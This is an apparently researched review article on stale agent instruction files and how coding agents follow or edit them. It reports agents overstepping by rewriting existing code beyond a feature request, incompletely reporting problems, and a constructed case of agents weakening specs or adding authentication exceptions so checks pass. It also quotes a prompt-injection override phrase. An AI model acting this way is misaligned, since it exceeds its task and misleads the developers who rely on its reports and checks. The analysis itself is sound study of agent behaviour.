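An agent can follow its instruction file exactly and still do the wrong thing if the file is out of date. The AGENTS.md of pyflow, a framework for analysing code without running it, gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. The command worked until July 2026, when the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. They then edited AGENTS.md twice without changing the line. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied this line and two other stale instructions, which had remained through four and thirteen later edits of their files. Agents often act on such lines. A check that used pyflow's AGENTS.md as its reference would also wrongly flag an agent for running the correct command.

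### Checking paths against the repository

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) measured how common inaccurate instructions are in 3,346 open-source projects. It covered the files that agents load by default, mostly AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the equivalent for GitHub Copilot, and checked two kinds of statement. A path claim describes the code by naming a file or folder, as in "Session code lives in `src/auth/session.ts`". A dependency rule restricts which parts of the code may import which, as in "`src/ui/` must not import from `src/db/`".

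To collect path claims, their program takes all code-formatted text that looks like a path, along with every entry in a folder diagram. It drops web addresses, placeholders and paths that Git ignores. It then looks for each path among the project's files as they stood in early 2026. A path also counts as found if it matches the end of a longer path, because an instruction file about one package in a large repository often gives paths relative to that package.

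The program found most of the 41,090 paths but not 2,182 of them. Many of the missing ones weren't mistakes. Ghimire reviewed a random sample of 180, with labels that a language model had proposed, and sorted them like this:

| What the missing path was | Number |
|---|---|
| a real error | 76 |
| not a path in this repository | 53 |
| a placeholder or example | 20 |
| text that the program had misread | 18 |
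| a generated or ignored file | 13 |

The estimate of real errors follows from two fractions:

```
paths not found              2,182 / 41,090 = 5.3%
real errors in the sample       76 / 180    = 42%
estimated error rate          5.3% × 42%    = 2.2%
```

Given the size of the sample, the true rate is probably between 1.9% and 2.6%. READMEs, which introduce a project to people, were about as accurate. The program couldn't find 12.2% of their paths, but only 29% of those were real errors, for an error rate of 3.5%.

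Instruction files are mostly right about where things are, but 58% of the checker's alarms would be false if a team used it as it stands. It also tests only whether a path exists. If `src/auth/session.ts` is still there but the session code has moved elsewhere, the checker counts the instruction file's claim as correct.

Ghimire and Damian estimate that 56% of the real path errors were present from the start. Some paths got the file's name wrong, such as `skill.md` for `SKILL.md`. Others came from a planned layout that nobody built, and a few seem to name invented files. Checking each path when it is written would catch these errors, which checking only for later changes would miss.

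### When correct paths go stale

To study the remaining errors, Ghimire and Damian replayed each file's history commit by commit. Of the 44,732 paths that were correct when written, 1,151 (2.6%) went stale. Because they could follow some paths for much longer than others, they also give a rate of 0.99 stale claims per 100 claim-months (one claim followed for one month is one claim-month). At that rate, about one of the median project's nine path claims would go stale each year.

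Among paths that went stale on a known date, the median time from writing to going stale was 20 days. This figure excludes the 97% of paths that never went stale during the study, so it isn't the lifespan of a typical path. Half of the paths were also followed for 1.7 months or less, so most observable failures were bound to be early.

Even so, the first week seems risky. About 34% of the dated failures occurred in that week, though judging from the published rate, it made up at most 9% of the total time the researchers followed the paths. They suggest that the code's structure may still be changing when developers write the file.

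By the end of the study, developers or their agents had fixed 706 of the 1,151 stale claims (61%). In practice, 61% of these fixes were made in the same commit as the code change, so no later session loaded the wrong path. The remaining paths, roughly 720, were wrong for at least a while. About 620 were still wrong after the first day, and only about 180 of those were corrected before the study ended. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days by then.

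Developers fixed 73% of the stale claims in AGENTS.md files, 59% in CLAUDE.md files and 43% in Copilot's instruction files. The study doesn't establish why the rates differed.

### Rules that the code never followed

Dependency rules are harder to collect than paths. A keyword search gave Ghimire and Damian 1,645 candidate sentences. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out the actual rules and translated each into a list of folders and forbidden imports, and Ghimire reviewed every translation. About half of the sentences with a rule were impossible to check, for example because they named a part of the system that didn't correspond to any folder. This left 184 rules in 115 projects. An ordinary program then read the import statements in the code twice, once as of the commit that added the rule and once as of early 2026:

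| When the rule was written | In early 2026 | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| no violation found | no violation found | 129 |
| flagged as broken | still flagged, with one exception | 51 |
| no violation found | flagged as broken | 4 |

Human reviewers confirmed that 33 of the 51 rules in the middle row were broken, which is 18% of all the rules. Most of the other 18 were false alarms because the check didn't match what the rule meant, often by missing an exception. The 18% is probably too low, because in a sample of 40 rules that appeared intact, the reviewers found five with violations that the program had missed. At the same rate, the 129 rules that appeared intact would include about 16 broken ones.

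In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, every forbidden import was older than the project's first instruction file, so the rule described an architecture that the team wanted but didn't have. Some files make this clear. One forbids imports of MUI, a library of interface components, and adds that the team is "actively removing" it. Other files give an agent no hint that the existing code is full of exceptions.

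A violation is therefore not necessarily drift. Code that never met a rule can't have moved away from it, and an agent that edits a file with an old forbidden import hasn't done anything wrong. Some of the violations that ContextCov reported in existing code may be of this kind, correctly detected but not evidence that anyone departed from the rule.

The number of violations is more informative than a verdict of pass or fail:

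| Rule | Forbidden imports when written | In early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| no MUI | 132 | 74 |
| no `encoding/json` in business code | 107 | 107 |
| `pwndbg/dbg_mod/` never imports `aglib` | 30 | 31 |

All three rules are broken on both dates. But the first team is making progress, nothing has changed for the second, and the third project has one more forbidden import than before, which someone should investigate. A sensible check would record the existing violations when the rule is added and then report only new ones. Ghimire and Damian also advise developers to write down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. An agent could then tell that new code must avoid MUI even though 74 old imports remain.

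Only four rules were flagged as broken later, which is encouraging, but the median file was observed for just 67 days. The result might be quite different over a few years.

### Whether agents break more rules

Ghimire and Damian also compared commits with and without visible signs of an agent, such as a line that names Claude as co-author. They looked at every later commit that changed code covered by one of the rules, and counted those that added a forbidden import:

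| | Commits | Confirmed breaks | Per 1,000 commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | 1,728 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Other | 5,752 | 9 | 1.6 |

The agent-assisted rate is about 1.8 times as high, but 14 breaks are too few to support a firm conclusion. Comparing the two groups within each project gave an odds ratio of 2.6, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2 (p = 0.21). The data fit a slightly lower rate for agents, no difference, or a rate several times higher. Leaving out a single project could move the estimate as low as 1.9 or as high as 5.4. Some agents also leave no trace, so the second group includes some agent-assisted work, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

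The researchers estimate that reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 54,000 commits. For now, there is stronger evidence that new breaks were rare in both groups. Far more of the disagreement between rules and code predated the rules than came from new breaks.

### Why 2.2% and 23% can both be right

In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) found potentially stale references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. "Context rot" is their term for the growing gap between an instruction file and the project it describes.

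The study used DOCER, an existing checker for READMEs and wikis, without adapting it. DOCER extracts anything that looks like the name of a function, class, constant, script or file, then searches the source code for each name in both the commit that first added the instruction file and the latest commit. A name counts as stale if it appears in the first commit but not the latest. DOCER discards names that appear in neither, since they may never have referred to the code. One stale name was `runDAGs` in a CLAUDE.md file from the dagu project, where the developers had apparently renamed the function while rewriting the interface.

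The 23.0% counts repositories with at least one flagged reference, whereas the 2.2% counts individual paths. DOCER flagged 230 of 18,048 references, or 1.27%. The average repository had about 51 references, and a single flagged one was enough to include it in the 23.0%. Ghimire and Damian's result is similar when counted per project, since 28% of their projects had at least one path that the program couldn't find.

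The 23.0% also includes false alarms. One of the two researchers inspected 50 flagged references and judged 32 genuine, 12 false alarms and six unclear. Some of the false alarms were ordinary English words that had once appeared in the source code. The median affected repository had only one flagged reference, so quite a few of the 82 affected repositories may have had no genuine problem. However, DOCER misses any reference added after the file's first commit. Treude and Baltes call the figure a sign that the method is feasible rather than a precise measure of prevalence.

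With the same corrections, the two studies give similar rates. If 64% of DOCER's flags are genuine, about 0.8% of the references had gone stale. About 1.0% of Ghimire and Damian's paths had gone stale, excluding those that were wrong from the start, which DOCER would discard. The results are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other, because one study mostly covers names in code, the other covers only paths, and both used data that the same group of researchers had collected. A single line is rarely stale, but a team with many lines will probably have a stale one sooner or later.

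### How developers maintain the files

Most instruction files get edited. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of them and found that between 59% and 67%, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit. Updates often came about a day apart and were mostly small additions. Commits to Claude Code files added a median of 57 words, and the median number of deleted words was below 15 for every tool. Of 100 changes the researchers read, 66 added instructions and 32 revised existing ones, while deletions were much less common.

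*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its recorded history. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% did so in wholesale rewrites, which are commits that removed at least three quarters of the file. After a rewrite, the files grew again, faster than before.

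Chakrabarti found that the longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If developers removed instructions as they became outdated, older ones should be more likely to disappear. He explains that people forget why an instruction is there. Only 0.9% of instructions record a reason, and without one, deleting a line might bring back an old problem.

Deleting an instruction may not show whether it is still needed, because another instruction may prevent the same mistake. Removing either one alone then seems harmless, but removing both lets the mistake return. Certainty would require testing every combination of instructions, and the median file's 39 instructions have about 550 billion. Because that is impractical, a short note giving the reason for an instruction is worth writing. Chakrabarti's evidence from real repositories is correlational, though he tested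 several other explanations and they fitted the data less well.

This is consistent with the quick repair of stale paths, because moving a file gives the developer an obvious reason to change the line that names it. Nothing similar happens when a rule about error messages stops being useful. Path claims are probably the best-maintained part of these files, so the rest may not share their low error rate.

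Chakrabarti suggests adding comments that explain the reason for an instruction and are visible only to the file's maintainers. In an artificial test, language models maintained a list of instructions over 51 rounds. Without comments, the list ended up 211.3% longer than a reference list, compared with 1.4% longer with them. Both lists satisfied only 44% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the list short but didn't help it satisfy more of them. They are still easy to try in a CLAUDE.md file, since HTML comments there don't reach the model.

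*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* examined 100 popular projects and found 24 whose instruction file had only one commit. The paper calls this "Init Fossilization", meaning that a command such as `/init` generated the file and nobody reviewed or updated it afterwards. All 24 projects had been active since, two of them with more than 1,500 commits. But as with specs, a single commit doesn't prove that a file was neglected, and it doesn't show whether a command or a person wrote it. Later commits don't prove that a file is current either, since pyflow's developers edited theirs twice without fixing the wrong command.

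Long files are also more likely to contain contradictory instructions. A language model flagged contradictions in 28 of the 100 files, and a person confirmed them in 16. One project's file gave both `packages/ui/components` and `packages/components` as the location for new components. Of the 16 files, 13 had at least 200 lines, compared with 42 of all 100. This is expected, since a long file has more pairs of lines that could disagree.

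Two instruction files in the same repository can also contradict each other. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, but CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject from different instruction files in the same repository. In 62 pairs (16.1%), an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed. Some of these differences are probably intended, because half of all 386 pairs concerned different folders or components. Where AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md exist side by side, they typically cover nearly the same topics but share few headings, so a developer who updates one may not notice the matching section in the other.

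### Finding outdated lines

The simplest way to find stale lines is to run a reference checker whenever the code or the instruction file changes. Treude and Baltes note that their procedure needs only ordinary Git searches and can run in continuous integration. Because the checker raises false alarms, its warnings should probably prompt a review rather than block the change. Treude and Baltes also propose using a language model to search the project's history for the new name when the checker finds that an old one is missing. This is sensible because the model doesn't have to determine whether the old name still exists.

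Another method is to link each document to the code it describes and give a warning when only the code changes. In *Codified Context*, Vasilopoulos (2026) describes such a detector from his own project, a multiplayer simulation of about 108,000 lines of code that he built with Claude Code. The project had a main instruction file and 34 other documents, most of which each covered one part of the system. This arrangement failed mainly when documents became outdated. In one case, a document about combat still referred to data fields that he had replaced, and the agent calculated damage from the old ones. The code looked fine, and the error surfaced only in testing.

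Vasilopoulos's detector relies on a list of which source files belong to which part of the system. When a session starts, a script reads the recent commits. If source files have changed but the matching document hasn't, the script adds a warning to the agent's context. Most code changes probably leave the document accurate, so a warning doesn't show that it is outdated. The script would also give no warning if somebody had fixed a typo in the document and left the outdated part alone. Vasilopoulos doesn't report how many of the warnings were justified. Even with the detector, he spent one to two hours a week keeping the documents current, including a review of all of them every two weeks.

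The two methods find different things, as a few lines from the login application's AGENTS.md show:

| Line | What changes | Reference checker | Linked-file warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session code lives in `src/auth/session.ts`. | the file moves | reports it | appears |
| Session code lives in `src/auth/session.ts`. | most of the code moves to a new file, but the old one remains | reports nothing | appears |
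| The database is PostgreSQL 16. | the team upgrades to version 17 | reports nothing | appears if the line is linked to the file that sets the version |
| Run `npm test` before every commit. | the team decides that tests before a merge are enough | reports nothing | doesn't appear |

In the last row, the code hasn't changed and the test command still works, but an agent that runs it before every commit is following a rule the team has dropped. Someone who was there when the team decided this has to change the line.

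## What agents do when the instruction file and the code disagree

An outdated line in an instruction file does harm only if agents act on it. Agents don't reliably follow even correct lines, so it helps to know first how often they follow them.

### How reliably agents follow a correct file

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a rule that is trivial to follow. The instruction file told Claude Code to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, and a program checked for it. Agents don't add this comment by chance, since it appeared in none of the 1,669 functions from runs without an instruction file.

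McMillan ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, varying the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule within it, and the number of instruction files. In the main set of runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compliance stayed between 60% and 68% in every arrangement, and none of the differences was statistically detectable. The study can't rule out effects of up to about six percentage points for the position of the rule or the number of files, but moving a rule to the top of the file is unlikely to help much.

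In some runs, a second file contained a contradictory rule banning ordinary comments inside functions. Compliance was 64.1% when this rule was present and 63.7% when it was absent. Two instruction files can apparently contradict each other without visibly affecting the agent, so developers have little reason to notice the conflict.

The task made a much larger difference. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when they built an analytics dashboard, but to only 45.1% when they reorganised a sidebar. Reorganising the sidebar was the only task that mainly involved changing existing code. The existing functions presumably lacked the comment, and the agents may have imitated them, but one task isn't enough to establish this.

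Compliance also fell as a session went on. With each further function the agent wrote, the odds that it would add the comment fell by 5.6% on average. At that rate, a 70% chance at the first function would drop to about 57% at the eleventh. However, a good part of the decline came in the first three or four functions, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan found the pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the result. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who reads only the first file of a long change will overestimate how well the agent followed the rules.

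Most rules are less peculiar than `// @tracked`, and an agent may satisfy them without paying attention to the file. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following a rule from satisfying it by default. They gave 12 models rules in system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and user requests, and the models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of them. Every model did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, on rules that went against what a model would do unprompted. A model judge took part in 87% of the verdicts, so the exact figures depend on its accuracy.

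The evidence is mixed on whether following the file makes an agent better at its task. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Compared with no file, files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% and generated files lowered it by 2%. Either change could be chance, but both kinds of file raised costs by around 20%. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that agents finished sooner with a file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives three possible reasons for a result like Khatri's: the average effect is small, good and bad effects cancel out, or the experiment couldn't detect the effect. The last is a real possibility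 here, since Khatri estimates that the design would have caught even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. The files clearly do change how agents work. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents used the Python package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

### Following a stale convention

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code consistently used another. In one project, the file required `print` for progress messages, but every module used logging. Each project had passing tests and a request for a new feature that required the agent to choose between the two conventions in four or five places.

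Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice in two conditions, for 320 runs. In one condition, the developer's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence intended to solve the problem. Without that sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the stale file:

| Without the extra sentence | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
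| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Runs whose final reply named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

A general preference for logging over `print`, for example, can't explain these figures, because each of the 16 kinds of convention appeared in both directions. In some projects the file required logging and the code used `print`, and in others it was the reverse. The exceptions were Claude Code's choices about how to store money and how to handle configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time.

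Claude Code usually detected the conflict but followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the modules were wrong rather than the file. A developer who reads such a reply can at least correct the file.

Codex CLI mostly followed the file without comment, but in 20 runs, a quarter of its total, it also rewrote existing code, although the request was only for a new feature. In these runs it removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. When Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced an enumeration called `Column` with string constants, as AGENTS.md required, and the tests could no longer import it. A failure like this doesn't prove that the new code is bad, since a team that wanted string constants would have had to change the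 tests too.

A conformance check against the instruction file would pass most of the new code in these runs and flag the old modules, even though the old modules were right. Where the agent rewrote those modules to match the file, the check might report nothing, because the rewrite removed the disagreement that could have revealed the stale line.

Agents followed wrong rules about 90% of the time, while McMillan's followed a correct one in about two thirds of cases. The models differ, but so does what the rules require. An agent can forget to add an extra comment, but to report progress it has to use either `print` or logging, and the file specifies which.

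### Why a written rule outweighs working code

Xu and Wu attribute the result to how the two sources reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, after a notice that these instructions override any default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly. The existing code arrives later, as the output of a file-reading tool.

Developers train models to rank system and user messages above tool output. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, gives tool output no authority of its own. An instruction file loaded as a system or user message therefore has more authority than code read through a tool. The model receives a line in the file such as "Use `print()` for progress messages" as an order, even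 if its author was only recording what the code did at the time, but receives a logger call in the code only as information.

A pilot with nine models by Huang and colleagues offers some indirect support for this. When they put contradictory rules in different places, rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tended to prevail over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills. The support is indirect because a tool's description is not the same as its output.

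An earlier experiment fits the explanation less well. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a `STYLE.md` file with ten rules, along with existing modules that broke four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, with two agent programs, the agents followed the document wherever it conflicted with the code, even when it required the worse practice, such as dividing money as floating-point numbers where the code used whole cents.

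Agent programs don't normally load a file called `STYLE.md` automatically, so the agents presumably opened it with a tool, just as they opened the code. If only the method of access mattered, the agents should have given the two sources equal weight. The tasks seem to have told the agents to reread the standard, which may have led them to treat it as an instruction. Models may also give more weight to an explicit rule than to a pattern they have to infer from code, regardless of how they access each one.

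Mohammadi and colleagues left the cause open. Xu and Wu think they have found it, because their extra sentence, also delivered as an instruction, reversed the outcome. But an explicit sentence about precedence would probably work under either explanation. A better test would compare the effect of the same line in AGENTS.md and in a file the agent happens to open, with nothing else changed.

Agents usually open specs and plans with a tool. If whether an agent follows a file over the code depends mainly on how the file reaches the agent, a stale spec should mislead agents less than a stale AGENTS.md does. If it depends mainly on explicit wording, a stale spec may mislead them just as much.

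In a further experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues compared a correct standard, no standard and a wrong one. Existing code demonstrated the better practice each time. Over 3,385 decisions, agents chose the better practice as follows:

| What the agent had | Better practice chosen |
|---|---|
| code and a standard that agreed with it | 100% |
| code only | 33% |
| code and a standard that required the worse practice | 0% |

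They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. That follows for this test, where the standard was wrong on all ten points. Most lines in a real instruction file are probably still correct, so it makes more sense to delete only the outdated line. Correcting that line is clearly better still, because the middle row shows that agents with good examples and no rule to the contrary used the worse practice two times out of three.

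### Following a stale command or path

Mehtiyev and colleagues studied lines that had gone stale in real projects. Besides pyflow's test command, they used a procedure for adding a component to aghub, which named a folder that had since moved, and a code location in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models. They planted 22 small bugs in the three projects. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then tried to fix each bug several times with the line left stale, removed or corrected, for 732 runs in all. The table shows how many runs used the old path:

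| Line | Left stale | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Whether an agent used a line in the instruction file depended mostly on its task. Every fix in pyflow needed testing, so nearly every agent ran the test command. In aghub, 39 of 40 agents looked in the old folder when the bug report was vague, but only 16 of 40 did when the report named the faulty function. None of the cog tasks required the misplaced file, so the wrong location given for it did no harm.

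Removing the procedure from aghub's file did not keep agents out of the old folder. In 20 runs, they guessed its location from the structure of the code. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run whether pyflow's test command was stale or removed, compared with 5.8 when it was correct. This result is exploratory, and the study found no clear difference for Haiku.

### Test commands that ran no tests

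The stale command in pyflow failed in a way that looked like success. Agents typically shortened the output by sending it through another program:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

Since the folder no longer exists, `pytest` runs no tests and exits with an error. But by default, the shell reports only whether the last program in a pipeline succeeded. Here that program is `tail`, which successfully printed the end of the error message, so Claude Code didn't mark the call as failed.

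In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, the agent made at least one call that tested nothing. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, such a call was the first check after the fix. The agents usually recovered within a couple of calls, and 79 of the 80 runs ended with the bug fixed.

Someone checking whether the agent followed the rule "run `pytest tests/ifds` after every fix" would find the command in the trajectory and count the rule as satisfied. A useful check has to include how many tests ran. The shell option `pipefail` also helps, because it makes the whole pipeline fail if any program in it fails.

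### What agents report

Agents used a stale path in 133 runs and mentioned it in the final report in only 21 of them. No agent suggested correcting the line, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Their task was to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was reasonable. But in most of the 133 runs they didn't mention the problem either, so the next agent will run into it again, and the maintainer may never hear of it.

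Whether Sonnet mentioned the missing folder seems to have depended on when it ran into the stale test command. If the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually ran into the command while checking its fix, and it mentioned the folder in 17 of 20 runs. If the bug report was vague, Sonnet ran into the command earlier, while reproducing the bug, and mentioned the folder in none of 20 runs. Perhaps a problem near the start seemed unimportant by the time Sonnet wrote its final report.

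The same model, also in Claude Code, mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 of Xu and Wu's runs. In those runs, the conflict was still visible in the finished code, where the new module used `print` and the others used logging. In the runs by Mehtiyev and colleagues, the agent had found the right path by the end, so it had nothing left to explain.

### Why the rates differ

Use of stale paths ranged from none to nearly all of the runs, while Xu and Wu's agents followed the file fairly consistently across most kinds of convention. One reason for the difference is that Xu and Wu wrote their feature requests so that the agent had to choose between the file and the code. In real work, many tasks never touch a given stale line, as happened in cog.

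The two studies also counted different things. Xu and Wu looked at the code the agent delivered, whereas Mehtiyev and colleagues counted any use of the old path along the way. The stale paths did almost no damage to the end result, since agents fixed the bug in 242 of the 244 runs with a stale line.

An agent discovers that a folder named in the instruction file is missing as soon as it tries to use it. A stale convention causes no such error. If the file still recommends `print` in a project that now uses logging, `print` works, so the agent has no reason to change course and the wrong choice stays in the code. Stale conventions are also harder to find automatically, because a script can detect a missing folder but can't determine which of two working conventions the team wants.

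### Whether the code should take precedence

Xu and Wu's remedy is to add one sentence to the developer's personal instruction file, which applies to all her projects. It tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, up from 4.2%. No agent rewrote existing code, every test passed, and in all 160 runs both agents reported the conflicts they found.

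That is a lot to gain from one sentence. But in every one of the 40 projects, the file was by definition the outdated side. The sentence looks much less attractive if the code might be at fault:

| File requires | Code uses | Team wants | Agent without the sentence | Agent with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | logging | logging | `print` (wrong) | logging (right) |
| logging | `print` | `print` | logging (wrong) | `print` (right) |
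| logging | `print` | logging | logging (right) | `print` (wrong) |

The study covered only the first two situations. In the last one, the agent has the same file and code as in the second, so it would presumably write `print` again, even though the team is trying to remove it.

This situation isn't rare. Most of the broken dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found were of this kind. Xu and Wu's sentence would give an agent reason to add more of the MUI library in the project that is removing it.

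The sentence could also make drift spread. Suppose an agent forgets a correct logging rule and writes `print` in a new module. The next agent reads that module, finds that it disagrees with the instruction file, and uses `print` too. After a few more sessions, `print` looks like the established convention. The experiment provides little evidence about such mixed cases, because its existing code always used a single convention.

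Suppose agents would follow the file or the code at the same rates regardless of which was right, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Then the sentence does more good than harm only if the file is outdated in roughly half of the disagreements or more. None of these studies measured that share, and it surely depends on the kind of line. If the line is "Session code lives in `src/auth/session.ts`", the agent should trust the repository, which shows where the code is. It should follow the file on "Run the tests before you commit", because the code contains no answer.

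Xu and Wu suggest training models to follow rules but to check descriptions against the code. That won't help when a line could be either a rule or a description. For example, "Use `print()` for progress messages" may be an old description or a decision from last week.

They also suggest that the makers of coding agents put the precedence rule in the system prompt. This seems premature, because the rule would then apply to teams that never chose it and are in the middle of changing a convention. A personal file is a safer place for the rule, but two developers on the same project could then get different code from the same agent. A check against the team's AGENTS.md would flag the developer whose agent followed her personal file.

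A more cautious approach is to have agents report conflicts without giving the code general precedence, and to explain known disagreements in the project's file:

```
- New code uses logging. Some older modules still use `print`.
  Don't copy them, and don't convert them unless asked.
```

This follows Ghimire and Damian's advice to write down the target and the current exceptions, and it rules out the kind of rewrite that Codex CLI made. It is unknown whether this would work as well as Xu and Wu's sentence, because they introduced the precedence rule and the request for a report together. It also helps only with disagreements somebody already knows about.

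An agent could stop and ask when the instruction file and the code disagree, but some models hardly ever do so when they hit a problem. When Mohammadi and colleagues deleted files containing values a task required, Claude Opus reported that it couldn't proceed in all eight runs. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never reported the problem and delivered wrong code each time, while Claude Haiku created the missing file in three of eight runs. A conflict between the instruction file and the code is probably even less likely to stop an agent, because it can finish the task by following either one.

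## What changes when agents may edit the files

An agent that finds a wrong line in an instruction file could correct it immediately. None did in the 732 runs on pyflow, aghub and cog, but elsewhere agents edit these files often. Zarzycki examined 106,279 commits that changed an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and found a coding agent's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, on 24.5% of them. In 36.4% of the projects, at least one signed commit changed the files after they were created. Both figures are rough. Agents were probably involved more often, because some tools don't sign their commits and some projects forbid it, but a signed commit may also contain text that the developer dictated.

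### Why developers allow it

The simplest reason to let agents edit the files is that they draft most specs anyway, so it would be odd to forbid them to change what they wrote. The agent is also the first to run into an error in a file. In pyflow, the developers overlooked the wrong test command, but nearly every agent ran into it. The agent then has both the incorrect line and the code in its context, and can correct the file in the same commit as the code. Otherwise a person has to do this work, which took Vasilopoulos one to two hours a week.

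Good files also become more useful with time. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) argues that every finished feature leaves behind specs that later sessions can use as context. It also warns that poor context is harder to notice than a poor prompt, which gives a visibly wrong answer at once. An agent working from poor context may write plausible code that breaks a convention or reverts an earlier decision, and the problem may come to light only weeks later, in production. The paper doesn't measure this, but the argument seems right, and it applies equally to a mistake that an agent writes into the file itself.

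### Why agreement becomes weaker evidence

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes and misunderstands the requirement in ten of them. A check against the spec catches nine of the ten and raises no false alarms. If the agent can't edit the spec, it has to fix the code in those nine cases, and one wrong change remains.

Suppose the agent may edit both the code and the spec. If it responds to three of the nine failures by changing the spec, four wrong changes remain. If it does so every time, all ten remain, as many as there would have been without a check. The final report is the same in each case, with all 100 changes agreeing with the spec.

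This can happen even with an honest agent. When it finds 60 minutes in working code and 30 in the spec, it may reasonably conclude that the team forgot to update the spec. An agent has even more reason to think so if its instructions include Xu and Wu's sentence and it therefore follows the code whenever the two differ.

### Four kinds of edit

The edits that agents make to these files differ a good deal in how much harm they can do. These examples are constructed:

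| Kind of edit | Before | After | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| correcting a false description | Session code lives in `src/auth/session.ts`. | Session code lives in `src/session/`. | the repository confirms the new line |
| recording an authorised change | A session ends after 30 idle minutes. | A session ends after 60 idle minutes. | a person decided on 60 |
| weakening a requirement to fit the code | A session ends after 30 idle minutes. | A session ends after 60 idle minutes. | nobody decided on 60, but the code already had it |
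| losing or distorting content in a summary | Never edit an old file in `migrations/`. New ones need a rollback script. | Take care with `migrations/`. | the old text contains more than the new one |

Corrections to descriptions are the safest edits, because a program can often verify them. In an example from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, a developer changed `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`. Anyone can run both commands and see which one installs the project.

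The second and third rows contain the same words, as in the earlier example of 30 and 60 minutes. But an agent can also weaken a requirement in ways much less obvious than changing a number. For example, it could keep the 30 minutes but add that "activity" includes automatic requests from an open page. Requirement 3 would look more precise, but a user who left a page open would never be logged out. Changing "must" to "should" or moving a criterion to a section on future work has a similar effect.

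In the fourth row, the agent may have made the edit only to shorten the file. The new line isn't false, but it now allows an agent to edit an old migration if it does so carefully.

A single commit can contain several of these kinds of change. Of the 100 commits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, 33 received more than one label, for example because they both added and revised instructions. A reviewer who sees four sensible corrections may not look closely at the fifth change.

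### One exception per session

Take a web application with 24 endpoints, the addresses at which its server answers requests. The instruction file contains the rule "All endpoints require authentication", meaning that only logged-in users may use them. Over five sessions, agents add these exceptions to the rule and change the code to match:

| Agent session | New exception | The agent's reason | Endpoints open to anyone |
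|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `/login` | otherwise nobody could log in | 1 |
| 2 | `/health` | the load balancer has no account | 2 |
| 3 | `/webhooks/payment` | the payment provider has no account either | 3 |
| 4 | `/avatars/:id` | emails show users' pictures | 4 |
| 5 | `/exports/:id` | download links in emails should work on any device | 5 |

The first exception corrects a rule that no application could follow literally, and the second is harmless. The third is acceptable if the server verifies in some other way that the message comes from the payment provider, but the new line doesn't require that. The team might argue about the fourth. The fifth is a security hole, because the exports contain customer data and anyone who guesses a number in the address can download them.

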